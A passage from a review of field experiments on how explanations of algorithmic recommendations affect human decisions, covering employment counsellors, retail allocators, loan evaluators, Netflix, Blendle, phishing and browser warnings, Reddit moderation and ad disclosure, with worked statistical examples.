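Factors that clashed with the rating also changed counsellors' confidence. When the panel listed college education, counsellors' confidence was about 0.17 points higher than at the other centres if they kept the high rating and about 0.06 points lower if they overrode it.

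In the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which the panel agrees with what counsellors already think. They identified the seven characteristics, such as age and the subsidy, that best predicted counsellors' final labels. Seeing the panel raised confidence by 0.284 points more when it contained at least four of these characteristics than when it contained none. The difference shrank to 0.078 when the comparison group also included panels with one such characteristic, and to 0.028 when it included panels with up to two.

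They interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. A counsellor choosing between two job seekers with the same risk may therefore feel surer about the one whose panel lists familiar reasons, and give that person the training place.

But the seven characteristics come from labels that counsellors chose after seeing the model's rating, so they reflect patterns in the model's ratings as well as the counsellors' beliefs. Some of the extra confidence may come from cases that were typical for the model.

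#### Why the two reports differ

The negligible average effect from 2021 and the large loss from 2024 are compatible. If a fifth of all ratings were high and college education appeared in a fifth of the panels for those ratings, the clash would affect 4% of cases. A loss of 13.9 points in those cases would lower overall accuracy by about 0.6 points, which few analyses of the average would detect.

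The reports probably also used different measures of decision quality. The first came out in 2021, and the researchers did not collect the later paper's outcomes until December of that year.

#### What six centres can prove

In the regression table, the interaction of −0.104 has a p-value below 0.001. That p-value assumes the 5,728 decisions are independent, but only six centres were randomly assigned, and the regressions as Wan and colleagues describe them do not correct for this.

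A permutation test takes the assignment seriously. Suppose that the panels had no effect at all. Each centre would then have produced the same decisions whichever group it was in, and the gap between the groups would depend only on which three centres the draw had picked. Three centres can be chosen from six in

6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

ways. A researcher can calculate the gap for each of the 20 and see how extreme the real one is. At best, the real draw produces the largest gap of all. But swapping the two groups always produces a gap of the same size in the opposite direction, so at least two of the 20 draws are equally extreme. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10. No result from this trial, however dramatic, could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 on this test. With eight centres, four in each group, the smallest possible value would have been 2 ÷ 70,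 or about 0.03.

The test used in the 2022 paper does not get around the problem, because it reshuffled individual observations instead of centres.

Differences between centres could have produced the result. If graduates near the three centres with panels found work more easily than the model expected, its high ratings for graduates would have been wrong more often there, with or without explanations. One centre accounted for 13,139 of the 21,261 registrations at the three centres without panels, so conditions in a single town could have shaped much of the comparison. The last months of the trial also fell in the first wave of the Covid-19 pandemic. Adjusting for the quarter removes the effect of a shock that hit all six areas equally, but not of one that hit some local labour markets harder than others.

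Wan and colleagues reply that the effect on confidence generally grew with the overlap between panel and beliefs, and that pre-existing differences between centres would have had to follow the same pattern to explain this. Coincidence is therefore a less likely explanation for the confidence result. The argument helps less with accuracy, because that comparison rests on one factor that was either present or absent. The belief clash is a plausible mechanism and the trial supports it, but a trial with many more centres would have to confirm it before an employment service redesigned its screens on this basis.

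The 2024 paper notes that counsellors sometimes have information the model lacks, in which case a visible disagreement could improve the decision. An organisation cannot tell in advance whether a disagreement will help or harm. The counsellors could not find out either, because nobody told them afterwards whether they or the model had been right. Wan and colleagues recommend giving them that feedback, along with the likely reasons why the model associates a degree with higher risk.

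### An easily understood model at a fashion company

A trial at Tapestry, the company behind Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, compared two models, whereas everyone at the job centres had the same one. Tapestry employees called allocators decide how many units of each product to send to each store. If they send too few, the store runs out, and if they send too many, some stock goes unsold.

In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) gave allocators recommendations from an interpretable model for half of their decisions and from an uninterpretable one for the other half. The interpretable model was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other applied machine learning to 16 weeks of sales and to information such as promotions and holidays. Recommendations from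 both models sometimes conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

The allocators accepted more recommendations from the model they could not interpret than from the interpretable one. They also did better with the former, even where the two models performed about equally well. According to Brown's summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, overruling the interpretable model led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue.

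To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. Their explanation is overconfident troubleshooting. An allocator receives a surprising recommendation, works out how the model reached it, and invents a reason why the model is wrong. She overestimates how well she understands the process, so she rejects the advice.

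An invented example shows how easily this can happen. A store sold ten handbags three weeks ago, six the week after and two last week. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the model forecasts 2.0 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 4.8 and recommends sending five. The allocator sees at once that last week's poor sales lowered the forecast. She remembers that it rained that week, decides that the drop was temporary and sends nine. Her explanation may be correct, but she has no way to test it, and she would have found a different explanation if the number had been different. If a complex model had recommended five, she could not have seen how each week's sales affected the recommendation.

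Neither laboratory theory predicts this result. The allocators did not accept more of the interpretable model's advice, as the competence theory implies, or do better by rejecting mainly its bad advice, as the checking theory implies. They did check the advice in a sense, but they checked it against their own story.

The trial cannot show that being able to understand the model caused all of this, because the two models differed in other ways. One used more than five times as many weeks of data as the other, a simple average, and also accounted for promotions and holidays. An allocator who knew that the simple average ignored an approaching holiday had a sound reason to change its recommendation. Two models can also be equally accurate overall but fail in different weeks, and mistakes that are easy to see lead to more overrides.

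Peer involvement also differed, because the allocators knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test the uninterpretable model. DeStefano and colleagues call this social proofing, meaning that people who are unsure take guidance from others with the same knowledge and experience. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and a model whose workings nobody could examine, so it remains unclear how well a complex model would do without colleagues' endorsement.

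Another workplace trial partly supports these findings. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment in which a ride-sharing company recommended locations to its drivers. Even without being shown an explanation, drivers followed the advice less often when it contradicted their own experience of a place at that time of day, and when other drivers were doing something different.

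Overriding an algorithm can also be useful. In a field experiment at an American car parts chain, which the same editors summarise, letting employees adjust the forecasts behind an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gain was largest for products with high margins and little sales history, for which the algorithm had the least data. The trial did not involve explanations, but it shows that they would have to increase overrides where employees know something the algorithm does not, and reduce them elsewhere.

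### Loan evaluators who could see the reasons

Two studies of lending report roughly that pattern. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2*, ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had about applicants, whether a person took part in the decision, and whether that person saw explanations of the machine's assessment.

When evaluators had both extensive information and explanations, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with decisions by the machine alone, and also narrowed gender gaps. Neither extensive information nor explanations alone enabled them to improve on the machine.

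Lu and Zhang's analysis suggests that the combination leads evaluators to reconsider. Evaluators connected newly noticed features of an application with others that had been overlooked, and some of these connections corrected the machine's mistakes. In a hypothetical case, the explanation shows that a recent change of phone number counted against an applicant, and the file shows that she moved to another city for a better job in the same month. An evaluator would need the explanation to have a reason to think about the phone number, and the file to find out why it changed.

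*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a trial with a similar design, the one in the *Management Science* special issue that varied access to an algorithm's reasons. Evaluators worked with limited or rich information, and with or without the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, and the size of the benefit varied across the four combinations.

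The algorithm was already very accurate, so most disagreement with it would have been unhelpful. For a yes/no decision,

gain over the algorithm = right overrides − wrong overrides

Suppose an algorithm decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly. An evaluator who overrides it 40 times and is right in 30 of them corrects 30 errors and introduces 10, leaving 920 correct decisions. An evaluator who overrides it 200 times and is right in 70 corrects 70 errors and introduces 130, leaving 840. The second evaluator corrects more than twice as many errors as the first but ends with fewer correct decisions than the algorithm alone. This could explain why Wang and colleagues found that the benefit did not rise steadily with the amount of disagreement.

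In an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the three researchers, said that showing people the rationale for recommendations did not substantially increase how often they disagreed, but made their overrides more selective and more effective.

Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often when the factors it highlighted seemed inconsistent with one another or with the case, which the researchers call self-contradiction. This disagreement was also more likely to improve the decision. Evaluators also disagreed when their general way of judging applicants differed from the algorithm's, but that disagreement did not improve decisions.

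That distinction may explain why explanations helped the loan evaluators but not the counsellors. A contradiction within one application is evidence about that application, whereas the counsellors' disagreement with the model over college education was a general difference of opinion, and the panel drew attention to it every time the item appeared. The comparison is speculative, since the two trials also differed in task, country and how they presented the explanations.

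The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes laboratory experiments on demand forecasting that fit this interpretation. Participants tended to give the algorithm's advice the same weight whether or not they had valuable information that it lacked. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when their own information justified a different forecast. This suggests that an explanation can be useful just by showing which information the algorithm lacks.

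The lending results also bear on fairness to applicants. Lu told ASU News that teamwork reduced rejections of people who would have repaid, without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. Such rejections are difficult to count because a lender's ordinary records do not show whether someone it turned away would have repaid. Researchers must either arrange for some of these people to receive loans or estimate whether they would have repaid, and the accuracy of the count depends on how well they do this.

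The two positive papers share two authors and much of their design, so they are not independent confirmations. Their results also differ for evaluators who saw no explanations. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, these evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions, whereas the editors of the special issue report that collaboration was beneficial in all four conditions that Wang and colleagues tested. Both papers support showing reasons to evaluators who have a full file. They are less useful to a lender whose staff see only a score and a short summary.

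### Trials that change several things at once

Companies usually want to know whether a new system makes money, and a trial can show this without showing what the explanations contributed. LinkedIn, the professional networking company, gave its sales staff alerts about customers who might buy more, with written reasons for each alert. The upsell rate was 17.0% with the alerts and 14.0% without them, a relative increase of about a fifth that was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.084). LinkedIn later reported 8.08% more renewal bookings from a system of this kind.

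The comparison was with no alert at all. A salesperson who received one learned which customer to call, when to call and why the model had picked that customer, and any of the three could have produced the extra sales. The total effect has two parts:

total effect = (alert alone − no alert) + (alert with reasons − alert alone)

The upsell figures give only the combined effect of the alerts and the reasons, which was 3.0 points. If alerts alone would have produced a rate of 14.5%, the reasons raised it by 2.5 points. If alerts alone would have produced 17.5%, the reasons lowered it by half a point. The published figures fit both possibilities equally well. A third group of salespeople, given alerts without reasons, would have shown what the reasons contributed.

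The LinkedIn trial tested explanations bundled with the rest of the system, so it does not prove that explanations themselves increase sales. The result is still useful to LinkedIn, which had to decide whether to use the whole system.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises an experiment with the sales force of a multinational pharmaceutical company. AI improved sales performance when researchers adapted work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to salespeople's ways of thinking. Without these changes, performance could fall below its level before the AI was introduced, apparently because of conflicting roles, ambiguity and lack of use. If training and incentives can determine whether a system helps or hurts, a trial that changes them together with the explanations reveals little about the effect of the explanations.

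*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines how far managers at the fashion retailer Zara followed price recommendations from a decision support system. The managers understood that the system was meant to make their work easier, but most were more likely to depart from its recommendations when they had too many to check. Zara then revised the dashboards to show managers the revenue they had achieved, in a form that was easier to interpret. According to the Spanish business school IESE, this had a strong positive effect on adherence, and the managers who had overridden the system most changed their behaviour the most.

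The new dashboards explained the results of managers' decisions, not why the system had recommended a price. Managers could therefore learn from experience whether their overrides improved results, which the employment counsellors could never do. This feedback may be more useful to someone who overrides too often than another list of factors.

The evidence is weaker than in the other cases. It comes from usage data for seven sales campaigns, and IESE's summary doesn't mention random assignment, so other changes between campaigns could have contributed to the result.

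### The trials compared

None of these trials took place in a hospital. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the published summaries or an effect not measured in the main comparison.

| Setting | Unit randomised | Comparison | Effect on reliance | Effect on outcomes | Explanation isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment service | Job centre (six in all) | Risk score with six SHAP factors, or score alone | — | Negligible on average; lower accuracy on high-risk cases, especially when the panel listed college education | Yes, but with very few units |
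| Tapestry | Allocation decision | Interpretable model or uninterpretable model | Lower acceptance of the interpretable model | More stockouts, lower sales and revenue with the interpretable model | No: data, complexity and peer involvement also differed |
| Microloans (Lu and Zhang) | — | With or without explanations, at different levels of information | — | Fewer defaults than the machine alone when evaluators had both explanations and extensive information | Yes |
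| Loan evaluation (Wang and colleagues) | — | With or without the rationale, with limited or rich information | Similar rate of disagreement, but better-chosen overrides | Better decisions than person or algorithm alone; fewer wrongful rejections | Yes |
| LinkedIn sales | — | Alert with written reasons, or no alert | — | Upsell rate of 17.0% against 14.0%; later, 8.08% more renewal bookings | No: bundled with the alert |
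| Zara pricing | No random assignment described | Interpretable revenue feedback, or earlier dashboards | Higher adherence | — | No: feedback on results, not reasons for the advice |

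## Live tests on consumer services: recommendations, security warnings and moderation notices

Online services can avoid the main weakness of the job centre trial, which compared only six offices, because they can randomly assign millions of individual users to different conditions. But they have no record of the right answer. An employment service can eventually see who stayed out of work, while a streaming service can record only what people opened, played or bought, not which film a viewer should have chosen.

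Services explain recommendations to encourage people to try something, and they explain security warnings and moderation decisions to discourage actions such as clicking a dangerous link or breaking a forum's rules.

### Written reasons on Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week A/B test on Netflix's mobile app with tens of millions of members. One group saw recommended titles with short written reasons that compared each title with something the member had already watched. The control group saw no reasons. A holiday romance, for example, might come with a line calling it funny and heartfelt, "much like *My Secret Santa*".

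A language model wrote the reasons. A second model, the judge, checked each one against a set of criteria and sent any that failed back to the first model with an explanation of the problem. If a reason still failed after three revisions, the system dropped it. More than three quarters of the reasons passed.

With explanations, members' viewing of titles they had not watched before rose by 0.2%, and sessions in which a member successfully played something rose by 0.3%. Both increases are relative and were statistically significant at the 0.05 level. For example, if members played something in 600 of every 1,000 sessions without explanations, they would do so in about 601.8 with them.

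Only a very large test can detect so small a difference. For a yes/no outcome, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the usual rate and d is the difference. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.0018, n is about 1.2 million. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers would have no realistic chance of finding it.

Kong and colleagues consider gains of this size meaningful for a single feature, and running the models cost only a few thousand dollars a week. But they published only the measures they judged most relevant to discovery, so the effects on total viewing time and cancellations are unknown.

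The test also does not show whether the explanations were faithful. The judge received the text and data about the two titles, but not the calculation that ranked the recommended one, so it could detect a false statement about a film but not a false account of why Netflix recommended it.

### Reasons that few readers looked at

People sometimes ask for explanations and then ignore them. For *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?* (2017), Ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues surveyed users of Blendle, a Dutch news service that selects articles for each reader. Of 120 respondents, 65 said it would be useful to know more about why they saw an article, and another 24 said it would be somewhat useful.

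In a 24-day A/B test, Blendle then gave some users reasons such as "Because you seem to like longer articles". Readers had to hover over a small icon to see them. The open rate, which counted articles users opened without asking for a refund, was 0.33% higher in this group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77).

Only 9.8% of the users who could see reasons ever looked at one, and this dilutes any effect:

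average effect = share of users who saw a reason × effect on those users

If reasons had made these readers open 10% more articles, the average would have risen by only about 1%. The published test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly 2.4% either way, so the test would probably have missed such an effect. Blendle's estimate of 0.33% is about as large as Netflix's 0.3%, so the two results are consistent, but only Netflix had enough users to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

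A second test at Blendle examined whether it matters to readers that the reasons given for recommendations are true. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Odijk and colleagues, 2018) reports that the service had chosen its reasons by comparing each article with the reader's habits. Someone who often read long articles might be told that an article was recommended for its length, even if length had played no part in the ranking. The researchers' new method changes one input at a time and measures how much the ranking changes.

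In an example adapted from theirs, a service scores articles by the formula 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.5c, where a and b can range from 0 to 1 and c from 0.6 to 1. The top article has the maximum value on all three inputs and scores 1.0, while the runner-up scores 0.75. Input c contributes the most points to the top article's score, but lowering it to 0.6 only reduces the score to 0.8, so the article stays first. Lowering b to 0 reduces the score to 0.7 and moves the article to second, so its place at the top depends on b rather than c.

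In a 14-day A/B test, readers who received faithful reasons behaved much like those who received the old ones. They opened an article within two minutes of seeing a reason 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the other group, and none of the differences was significant. Blendle welcomed this result because it could adopt faithful explanations without losing readers. But a service that chose explanations by how much people read would have had no reason to prefer the faithful ones.

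### Choosing among several true reasons

Microsoft's office.com suggests documents that a user may want to open and gives a reason for each, such as a colleague's comment on it. Several reasons often apply to the same document. In *Understanding User Behavior For Document Recommendation*, Xu, Awadallah and colleagues (2020) had the site choose at random among the four highest-ranked reasons for two weeks in 2019.

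They measured clicks, how long people took to open a document, and how often people recognised a useful suggestion. To measure recognition, they took all the suggested documents that users went on to open by any route and calculated the share opened from the suggestions. This is more informative than a click rate because it counts only documents the user turned out to want.

Reminding users that they had opened a document before led to fewer clicks and less recognition than any other type of reason. When colleagues had both shared a document and commented on it, mentioning the comment helped users recognise the document, but mentioning the sharing helped them open it faster. The best explanation therefore depended on whether Microsoft wanted to improve recognition or speed.

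The recognition measure does not account for suggestions that people opened by mistake. The researchers also showed explanations to every group, because they feared that removing them could make the service worse for users. Their experiment can therefore rank the explanations, but it cannot show whether giving one is better than giving none.

### Larger gains in shops and music services

Online shops report larger effects, but they often change the recommendations along with the explanatory text. In *Enabling Explainable Recommendation in E-commerce with LLM-powered Product Knowledge Graph*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a new system for recommending sneakers on eBay. Click-through, the share of displayed recommendations that people clicked, rose by 5.91%, and transactions rose by about 7.6%.

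The new system chose different shoes and labelled them with reasons such as "Same Brand". The old system used category names, which did not always match the shoes below them. The gain could have come from better recommendations, informative reasons or the removal of misleading labels, so the effect of the reasons alone is unclear, as it was with LinkedIn's sales alerts.

*Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-week test at the South Korean company SK Telecom in July and August 2025. Customers clicked on a new model's recommendations 1.48 times as often as on those chosen by staff, and 1.61 times as often as on those from an older machine-learning model. Only the new model's recommendations came with reasons. The model writes its reason before it picks an item, which made its choices more accurate in offline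 tests, so the reasons could raise click-through even if no customer read them.

For one week in August 2020, the Chinese shopping site Taobao tested generated sentences that praised the recommended item. *Controllable and Diverse Text Generation in E-commerce* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that these sentences raised click-through by 6.89% compared with user reviews, and by 1.42% compared with recommendations without reviews. If both figures refer to the same treatment group, reviews reduced click-through by about 5% compared with no reviews (1.0142 ÷ 1.0689 = 0.949). Taobao calls the sentences recommendation reasons, but they are closer to advertising than to explanation because they describe the item's advantages, not how the system selected it.

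*Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a YouTube Music "shelf", a row of suggestions on the home page that introduces listeners to unfamiliar music. The control group saw template reasons such as "Sounds like", followed by a familiar song. The treatment group saw reasons that a language model had written from their listening history, along with additional artists that the model had chosen. Over two weeks, the treatment group's engagement with the shelf was 22.43% higher (95% confidence interval 16.93% to 27.93%).

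In a follow-up experiment, the researchers switched off one part of the system at a time. Removing the written reasons reduced engagement about as much as removing the whole system, while removing the additional artists hardly changed it. This is good evidence that the reasons produced most of the gain.

The songs themselves could still have contributed, because removing the written reasons may have changed which songs reached the screen, even though the researchers kept the pool of candidates unchanged. YouTube puts a song on this shelf only if it has a reason to display. A template reason requires the song to be sufficiently similar to something the listener knows, but written reasons can get other songs onto the shelf.

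The result is also closer to Netflix's than it looks. A 22% gain on a shelf that accounts for 2% of all listening would raise total listening by about 0.4%, and by less if people listened less elsewhere. The control group also saw explanations, so the test measures the value of better explanations.

| Service and test | Comparison | Result | Did the recommendations also change? |
|---|---|---|---|
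| Netflix, five weeks (published 2026) | Written reasons or none | 0.2% more viewing of unfamiliar titles; 0.3% more sessions with a successful play | No change reported |
| Blendle, 24 days (published 2017) | Reasons behind an icon, or none | Open rate up 0.33%, not significant | No |
| Blendle, 14 days (published 2018) | Faithful or simpler reasons | No significant difference in reading | No |
| Office.com, two weeks in 2019 | One applicable reason or another | Best reason varied with the measure | No |
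| Taobao, one week in 2020 | Generated praise, user reviews or no reviews | Click-through up 6.89% and 1.42% | No change reported |
| eBay (published 2024) | New items with reasons, or old items with category names | Click-through up 5.91% | Yes |
| SK Telecom, eight weeks in 2025 | New model with reasons, or older methods without | Click-through 1.48 and 1.61 times as high | Yes |
| YouTube Music, two weeks (published 2026) | New artists and written reasons, or template reasons | Shelf engagement up 22.43% | Yes, but a follow-up tested the parts separately |

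### Persuasion and calibration

A rise in clicks shows that an explanation persuaded more people to try something. It does not show that the right people tried it. Suppose a service recommends a film to 100 viewers, of whom 60 would enjoy it and 40 would not. The table compares three invented versions of the recommendation:

| | Start it, of 60 who would enjoy it | Start it, of 40 who would not | Total starts | Calibration gap |
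|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 12 | 8 | 20 | 0 points |
| Flattering reason | 15 | 10 | 25 | 0 points |
| Informative reason | 21 | 4 | 25 | 25 points |

Both reasons raise the number of starts by a quarter, so an A/B test that counts starts would rate them equally. But the flattering reason appeals to everyone, while the informative one helps viewers judge whether the film is for them. An even franker reason would look like a failure in this test because only 16 viewers start the film, 14 whom it suits and 2 whom it doesn't.

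Some services use measures that come closer to measuring calibration. Blendle excluded articles for which readers wanted their money back, and eBay counted purchases as well as clicks. A service could also count films that viewers abandon after ten minutes or shoes that customers return. These measures are imperfect because people finish some films they dislike, but each would give the company less reason to use misleading explanations.

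Language models make persuasion easier because they can write a separate text for every user and item. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) uses this to steer people towards sustainable products. The prompts for its three sustainability-related versions differ in only one sentence. The aim may be good, but a shop could use the same method to promote its most profitable products.

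People and language models may not easily spot factual errors in recommendation explanations. For this reason, *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a study in which 216 people rated such explanations, advises developers to check the facts separately.

### Phishing warnings in a large company

Security researchers have an advantage here because they know which emails are attacks when they write them themselves. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun worked with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees between July 2019 and October 2020. The employees did not know about the study and received the emails during their normal work.

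About a third of the recipients saw no warning, and another third saw a short warning that the email looked suspicious. The rest saw a detailed warning that also listed reasons, such as a link that led to a different address from the one it displayed. The percentages below assume that each group received a third of the 117,864 emails.

| | No warning | Short warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
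| Clicks | 3,964 (10.1%) | 1,427 (3.6%) | 1,289 (3.3%) |
| Dangerous actions, such as entering a password | 2,994 (7.6%) | 998 (2.5%) | 893 (2.3%) |

The short warning reduced clicks by almost two thirds. Employees who also saw reasons clicked about a tenth less often than those who saw only the short warning, but this difference was not significant.

The reasons may still have helped a little, but much less than the warning itself. The researchers used a test that assumes clicks vary equally in all three groups, but they probably varied most among employees who had no warning. Including those employees makes a small gap between the two warnings harder to detect.

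The company also tried explaining mistakes afterwards, by assigning half of the employees to see a training page if they fell for a simulated attack. The page explained what had happened, pointed out the clues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes. Over the whole study, this group clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the group without training. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given employees a false sense that the IT department was protecting them. The training was voluntary and combined several elements, so the result doesn't show that explaining mistakes is harmful in general.

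### Browser warnings

Web browsers warn users when they cannot establish a secure connection to a site. These warnings come from a fixed technical check rather than an AI model, but users must still choose whether to follow or override an automated decision, as they do with AI.

*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) compared seven versions of the warning over ten days in August 2013, using 130,754 warnings that people encountered while browsing. Users clicked past Chrome's standard warning 67.9% of the time and a copy of Firefox's warning 56.1% of the time. Adding a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's warning changed the rate by no more than 1.4 percentage points. Restyling the Firefox copy in Google's colours made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the Firefox warning was more effective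 because of its text, layout or choice of default button.

Google then designed a new warning that said, in plainer language, that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card details. Google also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wanted users to understand the threat, and saw getting them to turn back as the second-best outcome (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015).

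A redesign of Google's security warnings was meant to help users understand the warnings and to get more users to heed them, but it achieved only the second goal. In a field experiment, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 31% to 58%, according to SecurityWeek. After Google released the design, the share rose from 37% to 62%. In 7,537 responses to short surveys, however, understanding remained low for every warning text tested, including the new one. The researchers credit the visual design for the change in behaviour.

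Many users seem to heed or ignore browser warnings for reasons that a general message cannot address. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just encountered a real warning, and found that their reasons were many and varied.

### Removal notices on Reddit

On the discussion site Reddit, people and automated tools remove posts that break a community's rules, and sometimes send the user an explanation. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used 32 million posts to study how explanations were related to what users posted later and how many of those posts were removed. According to the summary in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), users who received explanations tended to behave better in that community afterwards.

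Nobody assigned these explanations at random, and moderators may explain themselves mainly to people they expect to listen. Take an invented group of 1,000 users with a removed post. Half are newcomers, of whom 20% will break the rules again, and half are deliberate troublemakers, of whom 60% will. Moderators write to 400 of the newcomers but only 100 of the troublemakers. Even if explanations have no effect at all, the rates of repeat violations will be:

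with an explanation: (400 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) ÷ 500 = 28%

without an explanation: (100 × 0.2 + 400 × 0.6) ÷ 500 = 52%

Researchers can adjust for a user's history, but they have no record of whether a moderator thought the user had made an honest mistake. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules. And users who leave Reddit in anger have no further posts removed, which can look like better behaviour.

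In Microsoft's document study, such a comparison was misleading because differences between kinds of document hid the effect of the reason shown. Across all documents, users were least likely to recognise suggestions that mentioned a colleague's comment and most likely to recognise those that mentioned sharing. But when the researchers looked only at documents for which both reasons were available and the site had picked one at random, users were more likely to recognise the suggestions that mentioned a comment.

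Later studies of Reddit are larger or more careful, but still observational. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* examined 85.5 million posts in two communities over 13 months and found that seeing explanations addressed to other people was also associated with significant changes in behaviour. The UF Warrington College of Business describes a study of about 10,000 users in which post removal was associated with fewer later violations, especially when users received explanations. *Who, Why, and How* covers 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025 and criticises earlier research for treating moderation as uniform. It examines how users' later behaviour varies with who moderated them, what rule they broke and how the message was worded.

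Better rule-following is also desirable only if the removals were justified. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal, and only 18% thought the removal was appropriate. Some of the others may have been right, though many may just have been annoyed. If a mistaken removal led a user to stop writing acceptable posts, these studies would count that as a success.

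### Reasons for advertisements

An explanation can also reveal something the company would rather people did not think about. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, studied what happens when advertisers disclose how they used personal information to select an advertisement. They argue that people judge these uses by offline norms. For example, a shopkeeper may remember what a customer bought but should not ask the shop next door what she looked at there. Kim and colleagues expect disclosure to make an advertisement less effective when it reveals a practice that breaks these norms.

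RetailWire's *Will greater transparency drive a digital targeting backlash?* reports a study in which participants responded 24% less favourably when they learned that an advertisement was based on their clicks on another company's website. The figure comes from participants' answers, so the effect on actual purchases could be larger or smaller.

This explanation is a failure for the advertiser, but it may have done what an explanation should do for the consumer by giving her a fact that changed her mind. A company that judges explanations by clicks has an incentive to disclose only the practices people find acceptable, or to put the disclosure where few will see it. Many platforms already require users to click a button to learn why they are seeing an ad. *The Impact of Conspicuous Ad-Transparency on User Engagement* (2024) registers a one-week trial that would show this information openly,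 but the registry entry lists the trial as still in development.

### When the system is wrong

Recommendations and warnings have opposite purposes, but tests that isolated the effect of giving reasons mostly found it to be small for both. Netflix gained a fraction of one percent, and detailed phishing warnings led to perhaps a tenth fewer clicks than short ones. YouTube Music had a larger gain, but only on one shelf. Results also depended on the wording and on what the company wanted people to do. Hardly any of the tests could show whether users learned when to disregard the system.

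In the phishing study, every experimental warning was correct, because the company attached them only to its own simulated attacks. The study therefore could not measure over-reliance, because an employee who obeyed every warning without reading it would have had a perfect score. A real filter would also flag some genuine emails, and employees could use the listed reasons to work out which warnings were mistaken. This may be the main advantage of a detailed warning over a short one, but the study could not detect it.

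Chrome's connection warnings, by contrast, are often false alarms caused by badly configured websites or the log-in pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 warnings signal a real attack. If the new design raises adherence from 31% to 58% for real and false alarms alike, 270 more people turn back, about three of whom faced a real attack. That may be worthwhile, since an attack can do far more harm than a missed website visit, but users have become more cautious without getting better at telling real attacks from false alarms.

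To recognise it, they would need to know that banks seldom configure their sites badly, so a warning on a bank's site deserves particular attention. Felt and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which six non-experts thought they could ignore such warnings because banks have good security.

Users may learn from experience which warnings to take seriously. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Chrome users continued past only a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but about 70% of connection warnings, which are false much more often. This difference is consistent with learning, but the two kinds of warning also looked different, which alone may explain it.

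## What logs, interviews and surveys show about deployed systems

Usage logs record what people do but not why. Google, for example, could count how many people turned back at a browser warning, but it had to ask them why. Researchers who study deployed systems without varying the explanations therefore combine logs with interviews, surveys and observation. They can learn whether people read the explanations, what people check instead, and what unplanned uses they find for a tool, but not what the same people would have decided without the explanations.

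The most detailed studies come from medicine. Radiologists at a US hospital used AI tools that gave no reasons, and staff at a chain of clinics in Kenya could choose a long or a short response.

### Radiologists whose tools gave no reasons

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes ten months of observation of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large teaching hospital, covering more than 1,000 cases. The radiologists formed their own opinion before clicking to see the AI's result, so the researchers could see whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Most workplace logs can't show this because they don't record a first opinion.

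| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's main evidence | CT scan with many thin slices | Mammogram | One X-ray of the hand and a book of reference images |
| AI's result | Circle around a suspected nodule | Shape around a suspicious area | Age in years and months |
| Disagreement with the radiologist | Most cases | Large majority of cases | About two thirds of cases |
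| Usual response | Inspected the marked area and often revised the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the mark | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept the first opinion |

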